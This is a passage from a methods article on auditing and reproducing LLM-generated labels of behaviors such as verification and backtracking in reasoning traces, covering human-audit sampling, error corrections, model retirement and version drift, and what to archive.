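The simplest way to choose which traces people should check is by the annotator's own label. Suppose it labels 30 of 1,000 traces as backtracking. A random audit of 200 would include only about 6 of them. Researchers could instead audit all 30 and a random 170 of the other 970. If people confirm 20 of the 30 and find 3 missed cases among the 170, each missed case represents 970/170, or about 5.7, traces. The estimated total is 20 + 3 × 5.7 = 37, or 3.7%. The estimate is valid because the chance of selection is known for both groups, but it depends heavily on the three missed cases.

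In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) used the language model's confidence to decide which texts people should label. This cut the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in studies of politeness, stance and bias, and the confidence intervals remained valid. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, though, how texts were chosen mattered much less than how the analysis used the human labels.

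The annotator's confidence is also useful in the correction. A "yes" label looks the same whether the annotator gave it a probability of 55% or 99%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping these probabilities can make the corrected estimates more precise.

An annotator's explanations can also help identify its errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues), four language models labeled teachers' remarks in math lessons and briefly explained each label. A classifier that read only the explanations predicted whether the label was correct with an F1 score of 0.83. Explanations for wrong labels tended to be longer and to contain more words like "might" and "could".

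That score is less impressive than it looks, because the published figures imply that assigning every label to the more common class would score about 0.70. The classifier also did worse on labels that required more interpretation. Its F1 score was 0.48 for requests that students explain their reasoning, even after separate training for that label. Verification and backtracking probably resemble these harder cases. The models wrote explanations only when they assigned a label, so this method can find false labels but not missed behaviors.

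With any of these guides, it is a mistake to have people fix only the doubtful labels and then treat the whole set as correct. An annotator may label "Let me double-check. Yes, that's right" as verification with high confidence, even though the model checks nothing. If people review only doubtful labels, they will miss this error, and the measured rate of verification will rise as the phrase becomes more common. The audit must always include some traces with high-confidence labels.

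### What if the human labels are wrong?

All of these corrections move the curve toward what people would have reported, so human mistakes end up in the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if human labels contain errors, the measured sensitivity and specificity of a judge that grades whether answers are correct describe its agreement with people, not its accuracy.

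Like the annotator's errors, human errors can shrink or create a trend if they change with the model's style, but constant errors can only shrink one. Suppose the true rate of checks stays at 20%, and people find every check that is announced in the text but only half of the others. If the announced share grows from 30% to 80%, the rate they report will rise from 13% to 18%. Hiding from them which checkpoint produced the text doesn't prevent this, because the text itself is different.

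A majority vote among several people removes some random mistakes, but the labels can still be wrong, and Egami and Shin warn against analyzing them as if they were error-free.

Egami and Shin's own method uses three or more imperfect labelers, human or machine, and needs no set of correct labels. If their errors are independent, the labelers agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same true label, so each labeler's accuracy can be estimated from the pattern of agreement. The method then adjusts each label in the same way as the Rogan-Gladen correction. For a labeler who finds 80% of true cases and falsely marks 10% of the others, a "yes" counts as (1 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.29 and a "no" as (0 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = −0.14. The average of these values over many traces gives the true rate.

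The independence assumption is the one most likely to fail, especially when all the labelers are language models, whose errors tend to be correlated. Egami and Shin relax the assumption by allowing for features of the text, such as its length, that make it harder for every labeler to classify. With more than three labelers, researchers can also test whether the labelers' agreement fits the assumption. But neither this method nor a majority vote will detect a misreading of the codebook that all the labelers share.

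To see whether disagreement about the definition affects the trend, researchers can have two people label all the audited traces and correct the curve twice, once with each person's labels. If verification rises by 12 points with one person's labels and 2 points with the other's, the researchers have to clarify the codebook and have both people relabel the traces.

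## Can the labels be reproduced once the annotating model has changed?

A curve is easiest to interpret, and to correct, if one annotator produced all of it. But a training run or a follow-up study can outlast the annotator. Someone who sends the same traces to the same model name a year later may get different labels, or only an error message. Four things can cause this:

- The provider connects an undated model name to a newer model.
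- The provider retires the snapshot (a dated, fixed version of a model).
- The same snapshot returns different outputs for identical requests, even at temperature 0.
- The researchers change the prompt, the settings or the script that reads the replies.

Retirement is the easiest to notice, because requests fail. The other three can change the labels without producing any error.

### Names that move and snapshots that disappear

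In a request to a commercial model, a dated model name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` refers to one snapshot. An undated name such as `gpt-4o` refers to whichever snapshot the provider has chosen, and the provider can later switch to another. A script that uses the undated name keeps running after the switch, so a curve plotted from its labels may mix the output of two models.

Cloud platforms can also replace the model behind an existing setup. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft planned to retire standard GPT-4o deployments on its Azure platform on March 31, 2026, and to start upgrading them automatically on March 9. If a lab used one of these deployments to label traces throughout March, its annotating model could have changed partway through without any change to the lab's code.

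Undated model names also stop working when their snapshots are shut down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its August 2025 snapshot shut down, and which model it would then point to. OpenAI's current list gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for both the undated name and the snapshot. In late 2025, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would remove `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, another undated name, as the replacement.

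Two labs that follow a provider's recommendation could still end up with different annotators if they switch models at different times. A reply in the forum thread gives GPT-5.5 as the replacement for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, but OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol.

Providers give short notice before shutting down a model, compared with how long a research paper stays in use. Anthropic promises at least 60 days on its *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but its list shows only three months between the notice for GPT-4o and the shutdown.

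### Can researchers still call the original annotators?

Three of the studies discussed earlier used annotators that are no longer available or soon won't be. None of the papers gives a dated snapshot for its annotator.

| Paper | Name in the paper | Possible snapshots | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | probably July 2024 | available until January 14, 2027 |
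| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | May, August or November 2024 | August and November versions available until January 14, 2027 |
| Xue and colleagues | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | probably February 2025 | retired by Anthropic on February 19, 2026 |

The missing date matters most for GPT-4o. All three GPT-4o snapshots in the table existed when Zeng and colleagues published their curves, so a repeat with the August snapshot could differ from the original because the original used another snapshot. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns doesn't include the May snapshot, so it doesn't show whether that snapshot is still available.

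Gandhi and colleagues identified the model that wrote their priming examples as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`. The date distinguishes it from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot that Anthropic released in June 2024. Anthropic retired both snapshots in October 2025, so nobody can regenerate the examples through its API, but anyone with saved copies can still train on them.

Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than six months after the date on Xue and colleagues' paper, and requests to Anthropic for the model now return a "not found" error. Other platforms set their own dates for withdrawing models. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) gave April 28 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A methods section should therefore name the platform as well as the model.

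The shutdown of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027 will affect many more behavior curves. *AALC*, *Latent Reward Steering* and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also used GPT-4o, and *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* used GPT-4.1 mini, which has the same shutdown date. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few academic groups could count on that.

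Anthropic acknowledges that when a model is retired, researchers can no longer use it for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again. Until it does, outsiders can't use the preserved weights to check a label.

### Identical requests at temperature 0

Gandhi and colleagues ran their annotator at temperature 0 "for reproducibility". A language model scores every possible next token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the one with the highest score. This removes random sampling, but the scores can still vary slightly.

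The variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. Different chips or updated software can also change that order.

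Such small differences matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. For an annotator, this is most likely on borderline passages, where "yes" and "no" score almost the same. If the annotator writes an explanation first, one changed word near the start can also change the rest of the explanation and then the label.

For a curve, this noise usually matters less than a change of model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels change between two identical runs. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the measured rate typically moves by about half a percentage point. Labeling the same 200 traces twice is enough for a rough estimate of how many labels change.

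Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it return an error. In earlier versions of the API, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default. A pipeline with Gandhi and colleagues' settings would need editing before it could run on these models.

### Changes to the prompt and the parser

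Rewording the prompt can change labels even when the model stays the same, as it did in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's test of five prompts. So a lab that improves its prompt halfway through a training run has changed its annotator, even if it keeps the same model snapshot.

A parser rebuilt from the description of Xue and colleagues' pipeline could assign the wrong labels. Their prompt covers four numbered patterns, but their results table has only three columns, and the paper doesn't explain how they correspond. Judging by the definitions, the columns are patterns 1, 3 and 4. Pattern 2, reasoning from special cases to a general conclusion, has no column. Someone who rebuilt the pipeline and assumed that the columns were patterns 1 to 3 would report pattern 2 as cross-validation, and self-verification as error correction.

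A new model can also break an unchanged parser. Xue and colleagues' prompt requires a line for each pattern with "Yes" or "No" after a colon. If a new model puts that word in bold, a script that matches only the original format misses the answer. If the script records missing answers as "no", the measured rate of every pattern falls.

Token limits can cause a similar failure. Gandhi and colleagues allowed their annotator 512 tokens, which a newer model might use up on reasoning before it gives a count. Both problems are easy to diagnose if the replies are saved, and a corrected parser can recover the answers from badly formatted replies without querying the model again.

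### Three annotators on the same traces

Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens when a different model applies the same codebook. They had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro separately label ten traces from a Claude model, then repeated the test on ten traces from GPT-4o because one of the annotators was also a Claude model.

The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators. The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to three or more annotators.

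| Traces and label level | Opus–GPT | Opus–DeepSeek | GPT–DeepSeek | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude traces, actions | 0.851 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.759 |
| Claude traces, sub-actions | 0.804 | 0.685 | 0.640 | 0.711 |
| Claude traces, leaf categories | 0.755 | 0.624 | 0.588 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o traces, actions | 0.853 | 0.824 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o traces, sub-actions | 0.771 | 0.729 | 0.817 | 0.762 |
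| GPT-4o traces, leaf categories | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.675 |

Agreement falls as the labels get narrower, so a curve for a broad category should change less than a curve for a specific one when the annotating model is replaced.

Agreement on actions was higher for the GPT-4o traces, but not for every pair of annotators. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol agreed about equally well on both sets, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed much better with each of them on the GPT-4o traces. Whether two annotators are interchangeable can therefore depend on what they are labeling. Ten traces in each set are too few to show why. The annotators also ran in different agent programs, which may account for some of their disagreements.

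These kappas cover only *matched spans*, passages that all three models picked out as showing a behavior. The Claude traces had 523 matched spans, and all three models gave 330 of them (63%) the same action and sub-action. The paper doesn't report how many passages only one or two of the models picked out.

For a behavior curve, the passages that only one annotator labels may matter more than the ones both label. Suppose an old annotator finds 40 verifications in a set of traces, and a new one finds the same 40 and another 40. They agree perfectly on the passages both label, but the count doubles when researchers switch from the old annotator to the new one.

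Gao and colleagues tested whether the models find the same behaviors in five research papers, not in traces. The three pairs of models had agreement scores between 0.67 and 0.70, but their paper doesn't specify the measure.

They also compared how the models ranked the ten actions by frequency, using 25 traces from each of three agents. The rank correlations were high, from 0.88 to 0.99. This supports claims about which actions are common and which are rare, but a ranking can stay the same while the rates change a lot. If one annotator's labels are 20% reasoning, 10% planning and 3% reflection, and another's are 20%, 10% and 6%, the ranking is the same even though the second annotator's share of reflection is twice as large.

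They also measured the distance between behavior profiles, on a scale where 0 means identical. Two samples from the same agent were typically 0.06 to 0.07 apart, while different agents were 0.15 to 0.24 apart. They didn't report the distance between two annotators' profiles of the same traces, a small addition that could answer this question. If that distance were also 0.15 or more, a change of annotator could be mistaken for a change of agent.

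High agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are right. All three used the same codebook and library of difficult cases, and their training data probably overlapped, so they could share a misreading. For leaf categories, the kappas between models were roughly twice as high as those between models and people.

Agreement between two models is worth measuring in itself when deciding whether one can replace the other. But kappa doesn't show which model labels a behavior more often, and that difference causes a jump in the curve of the behavior's measured frequency when the annotating model changes.

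### A curve labeled by two versions

In a hypothetical training run, the annotating model changed after step 300, and the researchers later relabeled all the traces with the new version.

| Step | Version used at the time | Original curve | New version throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | old | 24% | 34% |
| 200 | old | 25% | 33% |
| 300 | old | 25% | 34% |
| 400 | new | 34% | 34% |
| 500 | new | 33% | 33% |
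| 600 | new | 35% | 35% |

Verification appears to emerge suddenly between steps 300 and 400 in the original curve, but the relabeled curve is flat. The same version change could also hide a real decline from 34% to 25%.

Relabeling everything is the simplest remedy, and it takes no human labor. If it costs too much, both versions can label a shared random sample. Suppose they label the same 200 traces, drawn from all six checkpoints:

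| | New version: yes | New version: no |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: yes | 42 | 7 |
| Old version: no | 26 | 125 |

The old version labels 49 of the 200 traces (24.5%) as containing verification, and the new one labels 68 (34%). The change of version therefore raises the measured rate by 9.5 points (95% interval about 4 to 15), which is enough to explain the whole jump. Using the same traces for both versions makes the estimate more precise. With a separate random 200 for each version, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 18.4 points.

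Labeling the same sample twice with the old version shows how much of the disagreement between versions is ordinary run-to-run variation. If the old version's two runs disagree on 4 traces and the old and new versions disagree on 33, rounding differences on the server are not the main cause.

Subtracting 9.5 points from the second half of the curve works only if the two versions differ by about the same amount on early and late traces, and a change in the trained model's style can prevent that. Suppose the new version gives a rate 2 points higher than the old one on early traces and 17 points higher on late ones. The average difference is still 9.5, and subtracting it makes the curve almost flat. But the rate falls from 25% to 17% if the old version labels all the traces, and rises from 27% to 34% if the new version does. Only human labels can show which trend is closer to the truth.

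The shared sample should therefore include enough traces from each part of the run to compare the versions separately on each part. If researchers saved the old version's labels for early traces, they can have the new version label those traces even after the old version is no longer available. Getting the old version's labels for late traces requires access to it, so anyone partway through a curve labeled with GPT-4o should collect those labels before January 14, 2027.

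### Open weights or a stronger closed model?

Researchers can download an open-weight model and keep a copy that no provider can change or retire. Zhao and colleagues used one, GPT-OSS-120B, as their annotator, so anyone with the weights, prompts and traces can rerun their labeling.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to produce the labels behind their training curves, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, to label the web documents. After January 2027, other researchers will still be able to repeat the document labeling with the original model, but they probably won't be able to do the same for the training curves.

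A reproducible label can still be wrong. The labels from Zhao and colleagues' annotator agreed poorly with a person's, so an exact repeat would reproduce doubtful labels.

The evidence from behavior labeling is mixed on whether closed models are more accurate, which is the usual argument for using them. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, was the best of the five annotators that Ahn and colleagues compared. In Gao and colleagues' human check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a company that generally publishes its models' weights, did as well on actions as GPT-5.6-sol and better than Claude Opus 5. Both human checks were small, but they are a reason to test an open model before assuming a closed one is necessary.

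A large open model needs expensive hardware. A hosted copy may not behave like a local one, because the hosting company can compress the weights or update its software. Even a local copy can give slightly different outputs on another chip, but researchers who run one can control such conditions, for example by fixing the software version and batch size.

If the open model is about as accurate as the closed one when audited against human labels, it is the better choice for a curve that other people will want to check. If the closed model is clearly more accurate, researchers can use it for the whole curve and also label the same traces with an open model, so that readers can reproduce at least one version of the trend. Both choices still require a human audit at each checkpoint.

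### What to archive

| What to save | What to include | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| traces | the exact text the annotator received, including observations and any cuts | relabeling with another model |
| prompt | the full text, with the codebook and examples | repeating the instructions exactly |
| raw replies | every reply, including failed ones and retries | fixing the parser, and comparing a retired model with its replacement |
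| model name | the dated snapshot, the name returned with the reply, and the platform | identifying which model produced each label |
| dates | when each batch of traces was labeled | matching a jump to a change by the provider |
| settings | temperature, token limit, reasoning settings and interface version | separating a change of settings from a change of model |
| code | the parser and the script that combines the labels | recalculating the published numbers |

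For an open-weight model, the archive should also include the weights or a checksum that identifies them, the version of the software that ran them, and the type of hardware.

Researchers should keep the prompt in their own files. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, so a script that refers to a prompt only by its identifier could stop working before the annotating model does. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a labeling script could check it before each run and warn researchers while they still have time to label a shared sample.
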